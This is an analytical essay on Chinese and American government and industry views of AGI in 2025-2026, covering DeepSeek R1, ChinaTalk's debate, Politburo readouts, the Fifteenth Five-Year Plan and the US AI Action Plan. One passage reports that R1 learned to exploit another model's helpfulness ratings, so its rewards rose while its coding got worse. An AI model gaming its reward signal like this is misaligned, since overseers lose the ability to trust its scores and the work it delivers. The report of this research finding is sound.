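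That spending can be considerable. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes testing four settings of a single parameter for one late stage of training, with each test using 256 chips for 36 hours. Together the tests took about 37,000 chip hours, a quarter of what DeepSeek reported for turning its base model into R1. The rental figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of chips. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* quotes an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates for V3 of up to several hundred million dollars. These totals can be compatible with DeepSeek's figure if they cover all of V3's development and not only its final run.

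The final run was still very efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that took 11 times as many GPU hours to train, on better chips, and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek had shown that a laboratory with good engineers and fewer chips could stay close to the leaders, although it had not built a frontier laboratory for $6 million. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leaders.

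### Two American lessons

Within about two weeks, DeepSeek's assistant overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store, according to Fortune (2025). Investors sold technology shares, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump said DeepSeek was a wake-up call for American industry but also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

The market fall reflected investors' expectations about American profits more than about AGI. They worried that customers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips or pay less for American models, and they could sell Nvidia shares for either reason without having a view on when AGI would arrive. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margins.

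Americans drew two lessons, to go faster and to tighten controls on selling chips to China. By April, ChinaTalk recorded, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was warning of an "AI arms race", calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" were growing louder, and OpenAI was saying that China meant to overtake the United States by 2030. Dario Amodei, head of the American laboratory Anthropic, argued for tighter chip controls in an essay in late January. He thought that DeepSeek's savings were in line with the normal fall in the cost of AI, and that the next generations of models would need so many chips that controls could decide whether China kept up.

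*Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes the opposite view of controls. It argues that R1's base model shows even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt progress, because better methods can partly replace better chips. That is true, but supporters needed only to claim that controls slow China down. Liang Wenfeng said in a July 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. R1 was also a poor test of the later, stricter controls because, according to The Decoder, Nvidia had delivered the H800 chips used in the training before the restrictions on them took effect.

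Both sides of this argument assumed that it mattered a great deal which country was ahead. R1 could have weakened that assumption, because being first looks less valuable if a rival can reproduce a breakthrough within months and then publish the method. There is little sign that Washington drew this conclusion in early 2025, when the usual response to a shrinking lead was to try to widen it again.

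### Liang's ambition and Beijing's welcome

Liang was aiming for AGI before DeepSeek became famous. In a May 2023 interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer*, he said his hedge fund was starting an AI company because his colleagues had worked on AI for years and AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could do next. In the July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated, he said a firm that only wanted to launch products could reasonably copy the design of Meta's Llama models, but DeepSeek had to study new designs because it was pursuing AGI with limited resources.

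He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their model design and training were weaker, and double that again because they made poorer use of data. He thought a lack of confidence kept Chinese companies from doing original work more than a lack of capital did. In September 2025 CTV News described him as having largely disappeared from public view since January. Judging by leaked remarks to investors from May 2026, which The Low Down published, he was still interested in AGI.

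We therefore learn more from R1's success about how others reacted to Liang than about what Liang believed. He met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi in early 2025. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate treats the two meetings as serious state recognition. But Chinese state media dated the meeting with Li to 20 January, the day of R1's release, so officials must have invited Liang before the worldwide excitement began.

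The sceptic in the debate offers a more ordinary explanation. Xi and Li meet many technology companies every year, and at Xi's meeting the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the car company BYD. That meeting was meant to show private business that the government's crackdown on technology firms was over. Liang's meeting with Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report. If Liang asked for a national effort to build AGI, he did not get one. The report later promised wide use of large models and "AI-enabled phones and computers", and included AI+, which had also been in the previous year's report.

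The sceptic is more persuasive here. A leader would want to meet Liang if he thought AGI was close, but also if he wanted to encourage the private sector during an economic slump. We could tell these motives apart only by what the government did afterwards, and it mostly worked on putting existing models to use.

### ChinaTalk's verdict

ChinaTalk published its debate on whether China was racing to AGI in April 2025. The believer's strongest new evidence was financial. Alibaba had just promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested over the previous decade. When the Bank of China announced its trillion-yuan programme, its chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security and made computing centres a priority. Allen Zhu, the venture capitalist who had called believers in AGI delusional a year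 before, said in February, "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI." The believer also argued that prominent Chinese thinkers who warned of existential risk from AGI must think AGI is possible.

The sceptic replied that Chinese investment was small compared with American investment. Alibaba's plan came to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China's programme came to $28 billion a year, against a planned $100 billion a year for Stargate, an American project to build data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI was worth $300 billion, while no major Chinese start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek, which had taken no outside investment. The sceptic also doubted that risk-averse state banks would bet heavily on anything as speculative as AGI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who led the party's new commission on science and technology,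 had said that China would not "blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint.

ChinaTalk's editors judged that the sceptic had won the debate, because there was no central AGI project and the excitement over DeepSeek had mostly produced new applications. Companies had added its models to products such as the messaging app WeChat and air conditioners. The editors agreed with the believer that DeepSeek had changed the discussion, and warned that their verdict described only early 2025.

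The verdict on whether China was racing is sound, but it is less useful for judging convergence, because the sceptic's figures show how far behind Chinese spending was, not whether it was catching up. Alibaba planned to spend more in three years than in the previous ten, so its expectations about something must have changed, even if an American rival still spent four times as much a year. It may only have expected more customers for its cloud services.

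### How Chinese readers met AI 2027

That April, Chinese readers came across *AI 2027*, a detailed American forecast of superintelligence written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. In its scenario, AI systems automate AI research and far surpass humans by the end of 2027. A fictional American company races a Chinese one called DeepCent, which has government backing and uses stolen American technology. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

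Chinese summaries appeared within a day. The most prominent ran on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, with a headline about superintelligence taking over the world in 2027. It listed the scenario's milestones in order, including AGI in July 2027, but left out everything about China. A user of the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes of an interview with two of the writers, ending the clip before the parts on racing China and on AI turning against its makers. Less prominent writers were bolder. One blogger described the scenario's espionage in full, calling China "East Big". Another, whose post had 24 readers after two weeks, retold the whole story faithfully but labeled it science fiction.

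Opinions of "AI 2027" varied in a thread on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that drew about 155,000 views. Some contributors took the forecast seriously, including one who noted that earlier predictions by its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had held up. Others called it semi-science fiction written to influence American policy, and many resented that it cast China as the villain. The forecast predicted that China would fully wake up to AGI in mid-2026, and a writer on Tencent's news site joked that it had surely woken up already.

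Readers of the mainstream versions thus learned that some Americans expected AGI within about two years and feared losing control of it, but not that the same Americans expected it to decide the contest between the two countries. The writers probably censored themselves, since the scenario's website remained open to readers in China. The authorities' lack of interest is weak evidence that they did not yet see AGI forecasts as a national security matter. But most of these posts had tiny audiences, and Chinese censors worry mainly about material that might stir up large numbers of people.

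### Alibaba's speech

Alibaba, a much larger company than DeepSeek, made the boldest Chinese statement of the year. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), told the company's annual technology conference in Hangzhou that AGI "now appears inevitable" but was only a beginning, and that the next goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. In an essay introducing a translation of the speech, the technology writer Afra considered it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

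Wu described three stages. AI first learns from human writing, then acts for people by using tools and writing software, and finally improves itself. The last stage resembles the American idea of recursive self-improvement, since the system would retrain itself and upgrade its own design. But Wu added that before it can do this, AI must learn directly from the physical world instead of from human descriptions of it, a condition that Chinese critics of language models would recognise. A carmaker's system, for example, would study raw data from vehicles and their use instead of customer surveys.

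His view of the path to AGI therefore mixed American and Chinese ideas, but he gave no date for its arrival. He described its power in terms of cured diseases, new materials and abundant energy, and did not suggest that the first country to build it would dominate the others. He did not mention any dangers.

Wu also had a commercial interest in superintelligence, since he presented Alibaba as the supplier of the computing power it would require. Zhang (2025) reported that Wu promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan already announced, and Alibaba's share price rose. ChinaTalk's editor found Wu's delivery sincere but thought investors' enthusiasm for AI spending was the best explanation for the new tone.

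Afra had spent five weeks among Chinese AI companies before the speech and found a "faith gap", in which people talked constantly about AGI without believing in it. Founders watched Silicon Valley closely and were ready to chase its next breakthrough. Some of this caution was political, as technology executives had stopped making grand predictions in public after regulators humbled Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020. Afra noticed the mood lifting after DeepSeek's success, so Wu's speech may reflect executives' greater freedom to make such predictions as much as a new belief in AGI.

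### What R1 changed

There is strong evidence in both countries that R1 persuaded people that China could compete. American investors and politicians acted as if they believed it, and Chinese commentators celebrated it. There is much weaker evidence that R1 persuaded anyone that AGI was near. Liang already wanted AGI, Zhu was "almost" convinced, and Wu did not mention DeepSeek. Wu's reasons were that AI had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of a doctoral graduate in three years and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those are achievements of reasoning models in general, most of them American. The readout of the Politburo's April study session also did not mention AGI.

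R1 did give people some technical grounds for expecting AGI sooner. DeepSeek's researchers predicted that machines trained in this way would surpass humans at any task with a reliable way to check the result. They also reported that the method goes wrong without such a check. When they rewarded R1 for answers that another model rated as helpful, its rewards kept rising while its performance on programming problems got worse, because it was learning to exploit the other model's ratings. They had no good solution for tasks such as writing, where results are hard to check reliably.

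How much this should have changed someone's expectations depends on how they thought AGI would be reached. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so people who expected AGI to come from automated research had good reason to bring their forecasts forward. Those who thought AGI must learn by acting in the physical world had less reason to, because a robot's actions can seldom be checked against a correct answer. In early 2025 the first view was more common in San Francisco and the second among the scientists who advised Beijing, so the same result could make AGI seem closer to Americans while mainly showing Chinese officials that their companies could keep up.

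## What Chinese leaders and state plans say about AGI, April 2025 to March 2026

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. ChinaTalk pointed out that such sessions take months to prepare, so the party may have started planning this one in January, when DeepSeek released R1. In August the State Council published its AI+ programme, and in March 2026 the government issued the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030. The plan mentions AGI, as the Politburo had in April 2023, but the published summary of Xi's remarks at the study session does not. Some analysts have used these few texts to argue that AGI is central to China's strategy, others that it hardly matters, and others that China's leaders are merely curious about it.

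### The study sessions of 2018 and 2025

The readouts of the two sessions on AI are similar enough to compare topic by topic. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) has the first in full, and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025) has the second in Chinese and English.

| Topic | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies to master | "Critical and core technologies", without examples | High-end chips and basic software |
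| Research | Disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems | Breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and AI to speed up other sciences |
| Uses | Industry, and a long list of services from schools to care for the elderly | Mainly industry |
| Risks | Analyse and prevent "potential risks" | "Unprecedented" risks, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Competition only | Help for developing countries, and global rules |
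| AGI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Much of Xi's message was the same in 2018 and 2025. Both times he called AI a strategic technology at the head of a new scientific and industrial revolution, praised China's plentiful data and large market, and asked for more trained people. He also used the same Chinese words to say he wanted AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Readers of the English versions could miss this because translators rendered *anquan* as "secure" in 2018 and "safety" in 2025.

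Some of Xi's language was bolder in 2018, when he urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI. In 2025 he still wanted breakthroughs, but the headline and first paragraph of the readout called for an approach "oriented" towards applications, which ChinaTalk took to mean spreading existing technology more than creating new technology. The Jamestown Foundation infers an ambition for AGI from the tone of the 2018 speech. The same reasoning would suggest that Xi had become less interested in AGI by 2025, just after DeepSeek's success. Neither inference is reliable, because Xi may have had different problems in mind in 2018 and 2025.

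Chips were certainly one of them. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since the first session, and in 2025 Xi asked officials to concentrate on making them at home. Bill Bishop of the newsletter Sinocism called the session bad news for Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei. Xi also admitted to shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's online translation of Xinhua's report omits that admission, so people who relied on the translation may have thought Xi was more satisfied with China's progress than he was.

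In DigiChina's forum on the session, Triolo thought the call for chips reflected a growing fear among Chinese leaders that the United States meant to race to AGI, gain a decisive advantage over China and use it. If he is right, Chinese leaders were moving towards Washington's view of how powerful AGI would be, whether or not they expected it soon. But he didn't cite a Chinese statement expressing this fear, and the readout doesn't mention the United States. Chinese leaders would also want a secure supply of chips if they wanted AI only for the country's factories.

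Xi's comments on AI's dangers changed the most. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, wrote in the same forum that the Chinese leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". Readouts of this kind usually contain a sentence or two on safety, but this one had a whole paragraph. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought the paragraph was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far.

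It is harder to tell which risks Xi meant, because he gave no examples. Wagner and Zhou noted that Chinese regulations dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, although the country's standard-setters and security experts increasingly mentioned existential threats. They thought it plausible, but unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk found a closer parallel to Xi's wording in documents that a new Chinese AI safety body had circulated at a summit in Paris. One of the body's aims was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

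That parallel is suggestive, but Chinese disaster plans also routinely refer to early warning and emergency response. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the national emergency plan, which the government had revised two months earlier. The leadership had promised an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, and ChinaTalk saw no substantial result by the following spring. The readout is good evidence that Xi wanted officials to take AI's risks more seriously, but only weak evidence that he feared losing control of AI.

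The paragraph on other countries was entirely new. Xi said AI could be an "international public good", which Singer thought echoed a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Venice. ChinaTalk noted that the scientists had described AI safety as a public good, since everyone gains when someone prevents a disaster, while Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself. In the same passage, he mentioned both common rules and helping developing countries acquire AI, which would also help Chinese companies sell it to them.

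### The professor who briefed the Politburo

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the 2025 lecture. He specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, and has increasingly worked on robotics. In DigiChina's forum, Helen Toner described him as an "old-school machine learning researcher" from outside the areas then booming. She took his selection as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in language models or AGI.

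But Zheng has thought about AGI for a long time. From at least 2016 to 2021, according to ChinaTalk, he described three challenges for AI:

- Machines should learn without a teacher.
- They should perceive and understand the world as people do.
- They should have self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour.

ChinaTalk thought language models had arguably met the first challenge, since they learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text. The third challenge goes well beyond the usual definitions of AGI, which concern what a machine can do, not whether it has feelings.

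According to Qian, Zheng would reserve the term AGI for a machine that senses its physical and social surroundings, acts on them and adjusts as they change. By this definition, a program that only processes data would not qualify, however well it did so. At a major Chinese AI conference in July 2025, he described systems that take a general goal, break it into tasks, act, and use the results to keep refining their behaviour. Such systems would improve themselves by learning from acting in the world, without having to design their successors.

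Qian calls Zheng's briefing the most direct example of such ideas reaching the top of the party. We don't know how much he said about them, because the party did not publish the lecture. The readout does not mention robots or embodied AI, though Xi called for developing "future industries", a category that includes them. The party may also have chosen Zheng for his other views. He had long argued for pursuing basic research and applications together, and had called AI a double-edged sword.

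Gao Wen, who gave the previous lecture in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. ChinaTalk finds it encouraging that both men who briefed the Politburo on AI have spoken about its risks. But Gao's paper came three years after his lecture, so it is weak evidence of what the Politburo heard.

At least one later Politburo study session touched on AI. The 23rd session, on 28 November 2025, was about what Xinhua's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025) called the online ecosystem, meaning mostly what people publish and read on the internet. CSET's summary of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* concludes that Xi seemed to think AI helps the party control the Chinese internet more than it threatens that control. He could believe that and still worry about AI escaping human control, so the session doesn't show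 which dangers he had in mind in April.

### The AI+ programme

The State Council's opinions on the AI+ initiative, published in August 2025, gave ministries and provinces a target of raising the use of new smart devices, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and similar products above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The 2027 and 2030 targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet them with systems no more capable than those of 2025.

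The drafters still expected a great deal from AI. In passages quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, they wanted it to reshape how people work and live and to produce a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces, the Marxist term for an economy's means of production and its workers. They called for large scientific models, companies that organise their whole business around AI, and AI agents in public administration.

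Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". This is a large inference, because none of the passages Jamestown quotes from the document contains the Chinese term for AGI, and Jamestown itself calls the capabilities in them "AGI-adjacent". An agent that processes permit applications may be useful in every town in China without being close to a skilled human across most intellectual work. The programme shows that the State Council expected AI to be powerful enough to transform the economy, but it expected that power to come from everyone using the technology.

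### AGI in the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

The Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* has 62 chapters, on subjects ranging from grain to national defence. AGI comes up in Part Four, on "Digital China", in the second section of Chapter 12, which is about improving models and algorithms. The Chinese phrase is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence".

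The drafters mention AGI in the second half of a sentence, after encouraging innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in which many systems work together. In the next sentence, they call for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop in step and find valuable uses. As Qian argued, the drafters evidently regarded AGI as something other than a large model with many uses. They also wrote that the state should "promote" general-purpose models but only "explore" paths to AGI.

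Chinese planners choose from a familiar range of verbs, and some commit officials to much more than others, so the verbs help show how significant the phrase is.

| Subject | Chapter | What the plan asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, basic software and four other technologies | 8 | "Extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
| AI+ | 13 | Full implementation |
| General-purpose and industry models | 12 | Promotion, in step with each other |
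| Embodied AI | 5 | Development into a new source of economic growth |
| AGI | 12 | Exploration of paths |
| Very large computing clusters | 12 | A study of the case for building them |

Two further comparisons suggest that AGI is a modest priority. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Johanna Costigan noted that the government's 2026 work report, which covers the coming year, did not mention AGI, and she inferred that officials see it as a longer-term goal. In the same forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. AI had become far more important to Chinese planners, but only one of those 52 mentions concerns AGI.

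The row on computing clusters matters because an attempt to build AGI by the American method would need them. Central control of China's scattered computing power was among the costly signals that would suggest a sprint for AGI, and the plan partly meets that description by calling for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing resources. But its stated purpose is to make computing power easy to use and cheaper for small companies. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, attributes the policy to waste. She cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that the rate of cloud use is about 28% in China, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies have tended to run their own data centres instead of renting computing power from large cloud companies, which use chips more efficiently. In 2026 the government was designing the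 national network for many small customers, though it could later serve a few large AGI projects.

The plan gives no date for AGI, and its economic targets don't suggest that the drafters expected it soon. It sets targets of keeping urban unemployment below 5.5% and increasing research spending by at least 7% a year. It also aims to lay the ground for doubling GDP per person between 2020 and 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7% a year. These targets would be strange for anyone confident that machines would match skilled workers by 2030. But a planning ministry that expected this might still publish them, because it might be reluctant to forecast the loss of most jobs in a five-year plan.

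Chapter 14 calls for a system of safety monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, in almost exactly the words Xi used in April 2025. It also calls for managing the risks of AI throughout its life cycle. These calls appear in a section that also covers deepfakes, leaks of private information and the registration of algorithms. Xi's new language on risk had therefore become a task for the whole government within a year, but the range of risks was as broad as before.

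### Whether AGI is central to the strategy

The Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025, before the plan appeared, that China has pursued both frontier breakthroughs and wide use across the economy since 2017. Wide use brings the party growth and legitimacy, while frontier research gives it technology that foreigners cannot withhold. A government therefore does not have to choose between applications and AGI. Xi asked for both applications and basic research in 2018 and 2025, and the plan also allows for both.

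Jamestown's best evidence that officials specifically meant AGI comes from below the top leadership. Two central ministries backed Zhu Song-Chun's institute, whose task was to build general agents with core human cognitive abilities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025, days before the study session, Shanghai's city government announced a programme that divided AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, which suggests it wanted more than better chatbots.

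The argument is weaker for the national government. Jamestown quotes a passing reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" in the State Council's 2017 plan, which set AI targets for as far ahead as 2030. But it later writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not name AGI. The two are consistent only if the phrase meant something weaker than AGI in 2017, in which case it is poor evidence of early AGI ambitions.

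The evidence from June 2025 has a similar problem. That month, the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models" (通用大模型) and models for particular industries. Jamestown says this wrote AGI into the "operating system" of industrial strategy. But nine months later, the Five-Year Plan uses the same term in a separate sentence from AGI. The plan supports Jamestown's claim that AGI had become an explicit national aim, but it undermines the way Jamestown counts every general model as a step towards AGI.

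### Whether adoption comes first

Rinehart (2025) took the opposite view early on, in *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. He begins with a question from an audience member at a conference, who asked why Xi tolerated even a narrow American lead if he believed what American laboratories were saying about AI. Rinehart answers that China is running a different race, to put AI into its whole economy as quickly as possible.

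He relies mainly on the April 2025 readout, and its headline supports him. His selection from the rest is less balanced. He quotes at length from Xi's remarks on industry, policy support and international cooperation, but leaves out the paragraphs on chips and basic theory and on unprecedented risks. The paragraph on risks counts against his contrast between Americans who obsess over safety and AGI and Chinese officials who care about adoption. He also cites a ChinaTalk report that most delegates at the 2024 session of China's parliament thought AGI a distant goal, although some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" the year before. The report is useful evidence about 2024, but it also shows that opinion could shift within a year.

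Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, offers a more flexible version in *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). He argues that Beijing's priorities and a shortage of resources have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of his article, published under the same title, lists these ways as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI with the physical world. The Five-Year Plan fits all three well. Chapter 12 calls for cheaper ways to train and run models, Chapter 13 sets the goal of seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, and Chapter 5 promotes embodied AI.

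Influential Chinese figures also put adoption first. Qian quotes Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, as saying that delivering AI to everyone is more important than chasing the grand narrative of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, considers the American pursuit of AGI philosophical and contrasts it with China's practical problems.

This evidence suggests that adoption is the higher priority. Kyle Chan went further in April 2026, telling a congressional committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). But only a month earlier, the Five-Year Plan had called for the country to explore paths to AGI, which makes AGI a goal even if it is a small, distant and badly funded one. Chan's own list also complicates his claim, because it includes embodied AI, and some Chinese scientists think the race to build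 that is the race to AGI.

### The embodied path

Qian describes how such scientists and company founders expect AGI to come about. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai, the company formerly known as Zhipu, gave a compact version shortly before it sold shares to the public. The process is a loop:

1. A multimodal model takes in images, sound and language, so that it knows more about its surroundings than text could tell it.
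2. A world model predicts how those surroundings will change if the system does one thing or another. Unlike a reasoning model, which plans in words, it plans by simulating what would happen next.
3. A robot or another body carries out the chosen action.
4. The result returns as a training signal, the model adjusts, and the loop begins again.

For example, a robot might predict that a full cup will slide when pushed, but the cup tips over instead. The robot's error gives it information that was not in any document. Supporters value the physical world because it is much more complicated than any simulation and never runs out of new data.

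This loop is slower than the American one. A program that writes and tests code can run thousands of experiments at once on a large cluster, while a robot needs time to push a cup and a person has to clean up any spill. American executives talk about automating AI research within months or a few years. Qian expects the Chinese loop to take far longer to close, so people who believe in it have reason to expect AGI later, even if they are just as sure it will come.

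Chinese scientists differ on the role a body plays in developing AI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects progress in three stages: language models interacting with people, then agents interacting with virtual worlds, and finally robots interacting with the physical world. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts embodied interaction last. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, thinks AI needs embodied interaction to understand the physical world but expects large models to remain the foundation.

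Companies are even more divided. DeepSeek has focused on mathematics and code, multimodal AI and natural language, and has shown no clear interest in robots. ByteDance and Tencent have invested more in world models, which American companies such as Google DeepMind are also building. Embodied AI is therefore not China's agreed theory of AGI. There is a clearer difference over automated coding, which Chinese researchers rarely present as sufficient for AGI, while many in the leading American laboratories think it might be.

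Qian describes the government's attitude as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and points out that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Of the three descriptions of Beijing's attitude, hers fits the plan best. The government wants to explore paths to AGI and names four technologies that might help, but it devotes most of the plan to other things.

Her claim that thinking about embodied AI is reaching top leaders has less support. She notes that the technologies in the plan's sentence match what scientists had been saying about AGI. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua had spoken in 2025 of swarms of agents creating collective intelligence, and Zhou had written in 2024 of combining general and specialist models. But Xi had already mentioned group intelligence in 2018, according to DigiChina's text of the readout, and in June 2025 the industry ministry was pairing general and industry-specific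 models for manufacturing. The drafters could therefore have written the passage without reading either scientist. They also listed embodied AI beside multimodal models and agents, without suggesting that AGI depends on it.

Their other reference to embodied AI, in Chapter 5, lists it among future industries such as hydrogen, nuclear fusion and sixth-generation mobile networks. The state's interest in robots is therefore easy to explain without AGI. That interest may still help scientists who want AGI, since they can present their work as embodied AI, which officials already favour, just as some present theirs as part of the AI+ programme. China could then spend a lot on AGI without its leaders having decided to pursue it.

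The embodied theory also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Chinese companies are weakest in automating software research, but they would have an advantage, and more time to solve the chip problem, if AGI depends mainly on robots and experience of the physical world. Qian thinks these constraints, the official focus on applications and sincere belief have probably developed together. If so, the theory may be less stable than it looks, because more chips, or convincing evidence that AI can automate its own development, would give the same scientists and officials reason to take the American path more seriously.

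## How the US government's account of AGI shifted, 2025 and 2026

While Chinese planners were giving AGI a minor place in their documents, US officials were saying less about it than President Biden's advisers had. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. His administration kept the idea of a race with China but, as Transformer describes, used it to justify a very different policy. For about a year, officials mostly treated the race as a competition for customers. In the spring of 2026, a new model from Anthropic alarmed several of them, and the president, his Treasury secretary and his technology advisers began to disagree about how dangerous AI was.

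### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance set out the new approach in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. He wanted to discuss "AI opportunity" before "AI safety", the focus of an earlier summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He said the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories.

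Vance also said that AI "will never replace human beings", in an extract published in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. He said industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point, because AI would make people more productive. By most definitions, AGI could do the work of most office staff, so Vance seemed to be ruling it out. But he might have said the same thing to reassure workers, whatever he expected.

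*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion article, quotes Vance as saying that his approach did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window". The American Bazaar reports that he also accused some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft.

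### The Action Plan

The White House turned this approach into policy in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan. In the introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) reprinted, the White House describes the United States as in a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Eight months earlier, the commission that advises Congress on China had wanted a race to acquire AGI, but a country could win the Action Plan's race without AGI, by selling ordinary AI products to more people than any other country.

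*America's AI Action Plan* describes the main obstacle to benefiting from AI as slow adoption, especially in large organisations such as hospitals, and not necessarily a lack of good models. AGORA's text of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry, places where companies could test AI under lighter rules, and national standards for its use in health care, energy and farming. It also calls for investment in robots, drones and automated laboratories. Abroad, the plan aims to "drive adoption" of American AI systems, hardware and standards. On the day it was published, Trump signed an order to promote exports of the whole American "AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and the applications that run on them.

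In a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, one contributor thought the plan's strongest message was that the United States should meet global demand for AI instead of curbing it. Another, Trey Herr, objected that it will be hard to say when anyone has won without knowing where the race is going. His criticism is fair, and the omission is informative because the drafters could have named AGI as the finish line, an obvious choice for people who expect it to decide the race.

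America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, still called for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems in the world, and it asked intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. It also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood", and proposed a military research programme on interpretability (finding out how a model produces its answers) and on methods for controlling AI systems. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. The proposal is also compatible with a fear of losing control of AGI, which would call for much of the same research.

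### Doubts about imminent AGI

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks posted the administration's most detailed public argument against imminent AGI. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post in full.

Sacks attacked the theory of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and quickly leaves its rivals behind. He reasoned that if the theory were right, one company would have been pulling away. Instead, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. Models still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He concluded that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

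Sacks's observations were reasonable, but they showed only that a take-off had not started. Someone who expects one in 2028 would also expect several companies to have similar models in 2025, since none of them can yet automate its own research. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change. His post is better evidence of how he thought power would be distributed. He expected many competitors to have capable AI, which he thought healthier than a single winner. Yao Shunyu, the Tencent scientist who thinks Chinese teams can quickly copy a proven method, holds a similar view.

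Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further than Sacks that month. He called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful" and said it had been "effectively proven wrong". At a September event described in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he gave the race a measurable goal: "The metric is market share." He suggested counting the tokens each country's models process, which would be very hard for Chinese systems.

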